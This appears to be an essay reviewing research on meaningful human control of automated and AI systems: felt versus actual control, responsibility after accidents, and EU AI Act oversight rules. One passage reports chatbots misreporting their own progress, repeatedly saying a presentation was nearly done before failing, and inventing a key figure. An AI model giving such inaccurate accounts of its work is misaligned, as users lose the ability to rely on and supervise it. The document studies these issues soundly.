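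Drivers wrote the comments in a questionnaire after their last run. Two coders agreed on 38 of the 57 factors they looked for in the answers, for a Cohen's kappa of −0.20, slightly worse than chance. Kappa tends to be low when, as here, both coders mark most factors as present. Even so, the drivers' explanations of what affected their sense of control are better treated as ideas to test than as findings.

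### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Drivers on real roads may judge their control differently, because a mistake could kill them. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of meaningful human control in 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. The interviews came from an earlier project and lasted 78 minutes on average. They covered safety, trust, control and responsibility, but the interviewers didn't introduce the idea of meaningful human control.

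Researchers found tracking failures where the cars did not meet drivers' safety expectations, for example in bad weather or on roads with poor infrastructure. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed safety rules, how confident they were and which driving mode they used.

The interviews can show what drivers expected from the car and whether it surprised them, but not how often or how quickly they took over, or whether the car would have crashed if they hadn't. If a driver says they always watch the road, a researcher can't tell whether this is true without a recording of their eyes. A driver can also report feeling able to take over in an emergency without ever having had to, so their confidence doesn't show whether they would manage it.

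Tesla may already have some of the missing data. When it gave people access to Full Self-Driving Beta, it told them that their cars would collect driving data and share it with the company. If Tesla cooperated and the drivers consented, researchers could compare a driver's account of a difficult journey with the car's record of it.

They would also need a wider range of drivers. The interviewers recruited active users, mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had selected the Beta users partly by their safety scores. Drivers who had stopped using the software after a frightening experience were unlikely to take part, although they might have had the most to say about losing control.

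### Moral decisions in a simulated fire

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) recorded both participants' ratings and their behaviour. The 72 participants worked with two AI agents, one after the other, to rescue victims from burning offices in a computer simulation. The agent scored the moral sensitivity of each decision, such as whether to send in firefighters for a critically injured victim, from 0 to 6. It kept decisions with low scores and passed the rest to the person, who could take any decision back from the agent or hand one over to it.

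The less autonomous agent handed decisions that scored above 3.5 to the person, and the more autonomous agent handed over only those above 5. For example, if a victim is far from the source of the fire, the temperature is above the safety threshold and the building will stand for another 40 minutes, the rescue decision scores about 4.5. The less autonomous agent leaves this decision to the person, while the more autonomous agent makes it. If the building will stand for another 60 minutes, the score is just below 3.5 and either agent makes the decision itself.

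Overall, the less autonomous agent left 71% of decisions to people and the more autonomous one left 19%. Only 53% of participants reported noticing this nearly fourfold difference. The question was open-ended, so a few others may have noticed it without mentioning it, but many seem to have missed it.

#### Unused overrides

People could override the agents at any time, but they exercised little of this control. With the more autonomous agent, they took back an average of 27% of the decisions that Verhagen and colleagues thought a person should make. This share varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people struggled to act on their responsibility.

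That may be true of some of them, but the standard for which decisions a person should make is debatable. It came from a survey in which 54 people rated how comfortable they would be with an agent making various decisions. On average, they became uncomfortable when a decision's sensitivity score reached 4.2. But a participant who was happy for the agent to make a decision with a score of 4.5 had no reason to intervene. As with the two radiologists, the log looks the same whether people agreed with the agent or weren't paying attention.

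Explanations changed people's behaviour more clearly than their reports. When the agents allocated a decision, they showed a third of participants the possible consequences of each option. These participants overrode the agents more often than those who saw how the sensitivity score was calculated or who got no extra information. The effect was small overall, but with the more autonomous agent it grew as decisions became more sensitive. The three groups' ratings of trust and of agreement with the agents' allocations did not differ significantly.

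Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, concludes from this experiment that people take on greater moral responsibility when agents explain potential consequences. People did take over more decisions, but that doesn't establish that they felt more responsible for them, since they could have taken over simply because they disagreed with the agent's likely choice.

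#### A score that hides the mismatch

Verhagen and colleagues also calculated a single score for meaningful human control from five components: self-rated control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, appropriate interventions and self-rated moral responsibility. They converted each component to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the person's score, because they regarded control as only as strong as its weakest part. The average score was 51% with the less autonomous agent and 47% with the more autonomous one.

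Using the lowest component as the overall score is sensible for a safety check, but it hides any mismatch between reports and behaviour. Someone who scores 0.9 for self-rated control and 0.2 for interventions gets 0.2 overall and may be dangerously overconfident. Someone with those scores reversed also gets 0.2, but handles the agent well without feeling in control of it.

How often each component was the lowest differed between the two agents, which gives a hint of what happened. Self-rated control was the lowest in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent, which left people more decisions to make, and in 12% with the more autonomous agent. Appropriate intervention was the lowest in 1% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 19% with the more autonomous one.

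However, the way Verhagen and colleagues measured these components probably exaggerates the contrast. Their questions about control came from the interview study with health professionals and included time pressure, which tends to increase when people have more to decide. Good intervention scores were also easier to get with the less autonomous agent, because it handed every sensitive decision to people and left none that they could fail to take back.

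### Explaining the effects of earlier instructions

Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that people might feel more in control of an agent acting on their earlier instructions if it explained the likely consequences. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested this idea with 34 people in a simulated disaster rescue.

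Before the rescue, participants ranked victims' characteristics, such as age and vital signs, by how much each should count. They also made choices such as whether to favour older or younger victims. A robot then picked which victims to save according to these priorities. Half the participants saw explanations of which victim it would choose next and how different priorities would have changed the choice.

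The explanations helped people predict what would happen. People who saw them answered 40% of the questions about future events correctly, compared with 26% for people who saw none. But the two groups reported almost the same control, averaging 3.10 and 3.12 out of 5 across five statements, only one of which was directly about control over the system.

Zhang concludes that explanations don't affect experienced control, but 34 people are too few to establish this. The data are compatible with explanations raising or lowering it by about 0.4 points. In Zhang's regression, each extra ten percentage points on the prediction questions was associated with a rise of 0.17 points in experienced control. If better predictions caused that rise, the explanations should have increased experienced control by about 0.23 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

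A higher rating of control also wouldn't necessarily have been more accurate, because the explanations gave people more information but no new way to use it. Both groups had set the robot's priorities, but neither could change them or override the robot during the rescue. One participant complained that all they could do was observe.

Explanations could increase actual control if they helped people give better instructions next time. About three-quarters of the people who saw the explanations thought they would help in this way. Zhang could have tested this by letting participants change their priorities between rounds and checking whether the robot's choices moved closer to what they wanted.

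### AI partners and chatbots

People who direct AI agents can often correct them during a task, so researchers can compare how much people intervene with how much control they report. Several recent studies recorded only one of these two measures.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) varied how much control 116 players had over an AI partner in a cooking game. The partner had learned the game by trial and error and was not a language model. In some rounds, players could adjust settings that encouraged or discouraged the partner's putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. In other rounds, they could see the settings but not change them, or couldn't see them at all.

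Players rated the partner as more effective and more enjoyable when they could choose its settings than when they could only see them, even after adjusting for score. Most also picked the adjustable partner for a final round when given the choice. But they didn't always use the settings to win. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to make the partner do one job and avoid the other, although different settings would have scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that players wanted a partner whose behaviour they could predict.

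The study recorded what players could change and what they did change, but players rated the partner, not how much control they felt they had. They may have liked the adjustable partner because they felt in control, or because choosing the settings made the game more interesting.

People can also use their controls more when their team is performing poorly. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings, with each member controlling part of its movement. In 12 of the 22 teams, the third member was presented as an AI called Alice but was a human expert. Alice's teammates used their controls more often and talked less than members of teams without a supposed AI, and their teams passed through fewer rings. Yet their ratings of Alice's leadership, helpfulness and trustworthiness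 improved over time.

Qin and colleagues think people were trying to make up for shortcomings they saw in the AI. Alice's teammates may have been working harder to control the spacecraft while having less success. But the third member of each all-human team was new to the task, whereas Alice was an expert, and the two kinds of team took part in separate phases of the experiment. These differences, rather than the belief that Alice was an AI, might explain the results.

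*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed evidence on people's reports of control when they use chatbots based on language models. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Many felt that chatbots had made them more capable, for example by helping them write emails, understand their emotions or question a child's doctors.

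Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to shape the world around oneself. They distinguish it from a direct feeling of control over the technology, and a person can have one without the other. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors and checked with it several times, each time being told that it was nearly done. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using AI because she felt it had greatly improved her life overall. A medical student who asked a chatbot for investment advice discovered only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. He laughed it off and said he had never trusted it.

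Neither of them had much control over the chatbot's work until they found the problem, however capable they felt in general. But these are individual stories and don't record how often people check, correct or interrupt a chatbot, so they can't show whether users who report the greatest gains supervise it more or less closely than others.

To test whether people's reports of control over an AI agent match their behaviour, researchers could log which of the agent's proposed actions a person opens, what they change and when they stop the agent. At some of those moments, they could ask how much control the person feels. The log would also need to include any instructions the person gave at the start. Researchers could plant a few errors to see whether a person who rarely intervenes would do so when it mattered.

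### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in which parts of control they cover:

| Study | Available control | Exercised control | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| George and colleagues | Two kinds of steering | Steering forces, reactions and path | Felt control after each run |
| Suryana and colleagues | Drivers' accounts only | Drivers' accounts only | Interviews |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Override always possible, but two levels of agent autonomy | Logged overrides | Survey on control, trust and agreement |
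| Zhang | Priorities set in advance, no override | Choice of priorities | Five statements, one directly about control |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | Adjustable, fixed or hidden settings | Settings chosen | Ratings of the partner |
| Qin and colleagues | Part of the spacecraft's movement | Logged control actions | Ratings of the teammate |
| Beacock and colleagues | Users' accounts only | Individual examples | Diaries and interviews |

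People's reports matched their behaviour best when researchers compared different systems. The steering experiment showed this, as did the firefighting study, in which people reported agreeing less with the more autonomous agent's allocations and overrode them more often. Reports and behaviour matched less well across runs with the same system, where George and colleagues found either no link or links in unexpected directions.

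The timing of the ratings may explain part of the poorer match. Drivers gave one rating for a whole run, but the failure was a single event within it. A driver who struggled to avoid the motorcyclist but had no trouble elsewhere might still give a high rating. George and colleagues suggest studying how perceptions change from moment to moment, which would let researchers compare each rating with the steering it describes.

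A more serious limitation is that the controls worked in all four experiments that let people steer or instruct the machine themselves and logged or fixed the result. Drivers could always turn the car, firefighters could always override the agent, the rescue robot followed its instructions, and the cooking partner received the settings that players chose. These designs can reveal people who underestimate their control, but they are poorly suited to finding people who feel in control when they aren't.

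Researchers could safely add some simulator runs in which an override has no effect. Drivers would probably notice within seconds that the steering wheel wasn't working, but someone supervising an AI agent might take much longer to notice that it had accepted a correction and then carried on as before, especially if they only saw the finished work.

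## Should feeling in control count towards meaningful human control?

Even if researchers knew exactly how much control an operator had and how much the operator felt they had, they would still have to decide whether the feeling makes the control more meaningful. The feeling could be part of meaningful human control, only evidence for it, or irrelevant to it. It could also be harmful if it hides who really had control.

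These views lead to different conclusions about an operator whose stop button works too late. Suppose she supervises automated forklifts from a warehouse control room. When someone steps into a forklift's path, an alarm sounds, and the forklift reaches the person two seconds later. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the alarm and press the button, and the command takes another half second to reach the forklift, so the brakes come on just as it hits the person.

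She doesn't know this. She presses the button several times a week, usually because a box has fallen into an aisle, and the forklift always stops in time because the cameras show boxes from a long way off. The button also passes every safety test, because the tests are done in empty aisles. If asked, she says she feels fully in control. She is right about the boxes, but pressing the button makes no difference to whether a forklift hits someone who steps out in front of it.

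### Experienced control as a component

Van den Bosch and colleagues describe experienced control as one of three "important and necessary" components of meaningful human control, alongside normative and moral control. They start from perceptual control theory, a psychological theory that people act to achieve their own goals. They argue that the leader of a human-AI team has a basic intention to stop the team from violating the values the leader wants to protect. But wanting to control a team is different from feeling in control of it; the forklift operator already wanted nobody to get hurt before she had a button.

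A better argument starts from their requirement that the leader be able to prevent moral violations and accept responsibility for what the team does. They report that health professionals tended to dissociate themselves from an agent's decisions despite instructions to stay critical. People who feel no control might stop watching a machine and later deny responsibility for the result.

Some driving studies seem to support the worry about watching. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024), a master's thesis from Radboud University, describes a 2016 experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers were worse at avoiding unexpected obstacles when the car steered itself. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, drivers using automation were worse at avoiding accidents even with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. But automation gave these drivers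 less to do and may also have weakened their feeling of control, so neither study shows that a weaker feeling of control caused the worse driving.

A strong feeling of control could also make people less watchful, which might explain why slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control in George and colleagues' steering experiment. The forklift operator may likewise watch the aisles less closely if she is sure that the button will work.

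Even if feeling in control kept operators alert, that wouldn't make the feeling part of control. Sleep also keeps operators alert, but it isn't treated as a component of control. Any gain in alertness already shows up in how fast operators react and what they notice, so adding a score for the feeling would count the same benefit twice.

The worry about disowning results is harder to dismiss, because accepting responsibility involves more than reacting quickly. But people can be wrong to accept or reject responsibility. A manager who set the forklifts' speed can't escape responsibility by saying that the machine did it. The operator doesn't become responsible for a collision she couldn't prevent just because she blames herself. If the feeling were necessary for meaningful human control, people could also end that control just by ceasing to feel involved.

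Beliefs about control matter in one way, since people can't deliberately use a control they don't know they have. An operator who hasn't been told about her working stop button is in much the same position as an operator without one. This is a reason to require accurate beliefs about control rather than a strong feeling of it. If the forklift operator's beliefs were accurate, she would feel less in control than she does now.

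In her case, all three of Van den Bosch and colleagues' components could look satisfactory. She feels in control, the forklifts follow the safety rules on almost every trip, and they move goods without hurting anyone, as she wants. The problem might stay hidden until the first collision. If an engineer told her about the delay, her experienced control would fall and the system would score worse, although the forklifts hadn't changed and she could now ask for a repair.

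### Experienced control as evidence

Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency gives an empirical basis to the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The argument relies on a "proximity scale" of reasons that Giulio Mecacci, Tiebosch's thesis supervisor, published with Filippo Santoni de Sio in 2019.

Reasons lie on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are immediate and specific, such as wanting to lock a door, while distal reasons are more general, such as not wanting burglars in the house. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested two rules that a designer might use. A system should respond to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it should respond to the most proximal of the reasons that remain. A system that follows these rules can ignore a command and still be under meaningful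 human control, if obeying would defeat what the person ultimately wants.

People's sense of agency appears to follow a similar pattern. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment felt more in control of the dot when the computer ignored key presses that would have steered it away from the target. Tiebosch cites a similar experiment by Inoue and colleagues (2017), in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even though they knew about it. Ueda and colleagues (2021) had people follow a moving target with a joystick and found that automation improved both their performance and their sense of agency, as long as they still contributed a little.

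Tiebosch concludes that people feel in control when a machine does what they intend, even if it doesn't obey every command. On this view, researchers could use measures of that feeling, such as intentional binding, to help judge whether a system is under meaningful human control. That makes the feeling evidence of control rather than part of it. But Tiebosch isn't entirely consistent about this, and also states that people must perceive their control as significant, which would make the perception a requirement.

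The main difficulty is that the feeling of control depends largely on what a system did, while tracking depends on what it would have done if people's reasons had been different. In Wen and colleagues' study, the computer's help made students feel more in control of the dot, but it also made the dot less responsive to them, because the computer would have overruled them if they had changed their minds.

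Tiebosch also has to explain why automation sometimes lowers the sense of agency, as it did in Berberian and colleagues' flight task. Tiebosch attributes the drop to automation removing people from the decision. But the participants presumably wanted their aircraft to avoid the other one, and the automation served that distal goal. In a 2017 study of remotely operated construction machinery by Tanimoto and colleagues, the sense of agency fell sharply when the automation pursued a goal instead of helping with the machine's trajectory. Tiebosch suggests that the operators may have understood the goal differently.

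That may be right, but it comes close to making the theory impossible to refute. If a rise in felt control counts as a sign that person and machine are aligned, and a fall counts as a sign of misalignment that nobody measured, every result fits the theory. Researchers could test it by recording people's intentions beforehand. In the flight task, for example, participants could privately choose a heading before seeing the system's choice. If alignment is what matters, their sense of agency should fall much more when the two headings differ than when they match.

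An operator's sense of agency is also a poor guide to meaningful human control when the system should respond to someone else's reasons. If a forklift does not carry out her order to drive through a crowded aisle, it may be working as its designers rightly intended, but she will probably feel less in control.

People's reports of feeling in control are still some evidence that they have control, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people without control report the same feeling. Suppose half of all operators have effective control, and 90% of them say they feel in control. Suppose 60% of the other operators also say so. Learning that an operator feels in control then raises the probability that she has effective control from 50% to only 60%. If only 10% of the operators without effective control said they felt in control, the probability would rise to 90%.

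With the first set of numbers, an operator's report that she does not feel in control is more informative than a report that she does. The negative report raises the probability that she lacks control from 50% to 80%. An organisation could reasonably investigate every negative report while giving little weight to the positive ones.

The forklift operator's report is good evidence that she can stop a forklift for a fallen box, because she has done it many times. It is almost no evidence that she can stop one for a person who steps out suddenly, since she has never faced that emergency and would feel the same whether or not the button worked in time. Someone with a stopwatch could settle this in an afternoon. Her feeling would then add nothing to the evidence about her control, though it would still show that her training had misled her.

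### Control without the feeling, and blame without the control

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*), argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Wood criticises campaigners who demand human control over each attack, arguing that this demand, taken literally, would rule out anti-missile defences that have to act faster than people can.

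Wood locates control in the choices people make before launch. For example, an anti-tank weapon's sensors might be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites, or use it near farms only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its users know it well enough to foresee what it will do and can set limits on it.

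Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", which can happen when software recommends targets and people defer to it. A human still makes every final choice, but Wood holds that people who only defer do not have meaningful control. The recruiter in the hiring example defers in much the same way when she approves her weekly list.

Wood doesn't discuss how much control anyone feels, so the article doesn't reject experienced control as a component of meaningful human control. But its account of control doesn't depend on that feeling. Commanders have control because they understand the weapon and set its limits, even if they feel helpless after the launch. People who defer to software lack control even if they feel in charge.

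Wood's account sets a low bar for control. Wood argues that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. Many people who call for meaningful human control want it to rule out such use, but under Wood's definition they would need further rules to do so.

In the warehouse, Wood's approach shifts the focus from the button to the speed limit. At half the speed, a forklift would take four seconds to reach the person, and the brakes would come on with two seconds to spare. Whoever sets the speed limit therefore has control over these collisions, and the operator has it only if she can set the limit. Her button also fails an older test. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes considered the opportunity for timely human action and intervention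 one of the essential elements in their early work on the concept.

After a collision, however, investigators may look first at the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in industry, describes a moral crumple zone as protecting the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

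Chiodo and colleagues discuss a possible example of this, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an employee at the wheel. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified them. It warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly the minimum time a person needs to react. The employee, who had been looking down and allegedly watching a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged the employee but not Uber.

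The employee had some control, because someone watching the road might have braked before the warning came. But Uber had designed a job in which control depended on watching the road for long periods with nothing to do, which people are bad at. Chiodo and colleagues criticise the company's safety culture and argue that the law should not let a company avoid its share of the blame because a human operator was present.

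Ordinary people may also blame the operator regardless of how well the system was designed. A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage system that misclassified a patient and caused a preventable death. In the first experiment, people blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse had to approve the system's decisions or only intervene when necessary. They blamed the nurse much less when the system ran without human oversight.

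The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking condition and the tracing condition, which requires a responsible person who properly understands the system. When the system met neither, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board somewhat more, but they blamed the nurse just as much as when it met both. These were judgements about short fictional stories, and a court would hear far more evidence. Still, they suggest that people do not automatically blame operators less when a system is badly designed.

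A strong feeling of control could make an operator's position worse. The forklift operator's employer could give her a live map, a button with a satisfying click and a message that she is in charge. None of this would make the brakes respond sooner. But after a collision, the log would show that she pressed the button half a second before impact, and a staff survey would show that she had felt fully in control. Her employer could use both to argue that a quicker operator would have prevented the accident, and she might agree. Encouraging people to accept responsibility, which seemed to be the best reason for counting the feeling as a component, is desirable only when they could have changed the result.

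Experienced control can affect how much blame people deserve, even though it adds nothing to the control they actually have. If the operator reasonably believes that her button works in time, she has no reason to ask for a lower speed limit. A colleague with the same button who knows about the delay and keeps quiet deserves more blame.

### What the control is for

How much feeling in control should count also depends on the purpose of human control. If the purpose is to prevent collisions, the operator's feeling matters only through its effect on what she does, and a warehouse manager should choose whichever design leads to fewer injuries. If the purpose is to make someone answerable, the relevant facts are what the operator knew and could do.

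If people want control because they care about their working lives, feeling in control can matter for its own sake. Someone who spends eight hours a day feeling like a bystander has a worse job, even if the forklifts are safe. This is a good reason to ask operators how much control they feel, but it has little to do with whether the forklifts are under meaningful human control.

When an organisation mainly wants to reassure its customers or the public, an operator who confidently says she is in charge may serve that purpose well, whether or not she is right. Outsiders should therefore be most suspicious of reports of control when an organisation uses them as advertising.

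The operator's feeling of control also can't substitute for anyone else's. The workers who walk through the aisles bear most of the risk, and they may feel no control over the forklifts. A survey of the control room would miss this. Giving those workers their own emergency stop might do more for safety than any improvement to the operator's.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

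The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when something is going wrong, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

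These provisions don't require overseers to feel in control, and a feeling of control can't satisfy the provisions. The recruiter may be sure that she runs the selection, but she can't interpret the scores. Only one item on the list is plainly about a state of mind, and it requires some self-doubt, because overseers must remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output.

The forklift button shows how an organisation could follow the wording without achieving the purpose. Suppose the forklifts count as high-risk. Their stop button brings them to a halt, so a careless inspector might be satisfied. But if a forklift stops only after hitting someone who steps out in front of it, the button hasn't prevented or minimised the risk to that person.

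Chiodo and colleagues go further and argue that the word "effective" suggests that oversight by a human who can only stop a system is not enough. This reading is debatable, because the legal article mentions a stop button and requires oversight in proportion to the risk. They have a stronger case when they argue that the law gives designers little guidance on which arrangements would be good enough.

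The EU's data protection law generally restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, and giving a human the final decision does not always avoid that restriction. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, lenders made the final decisions about loans, but the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The ruling depended on how much the score influenced the result, so a loan officer's feeling of having made the decision would not have changed it.

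The AI Act's oversight duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Organisations should check the latest version of the Act for the date that applies to their system. The delay in the forklift's brakes is worth fixing regardless of which date applies.
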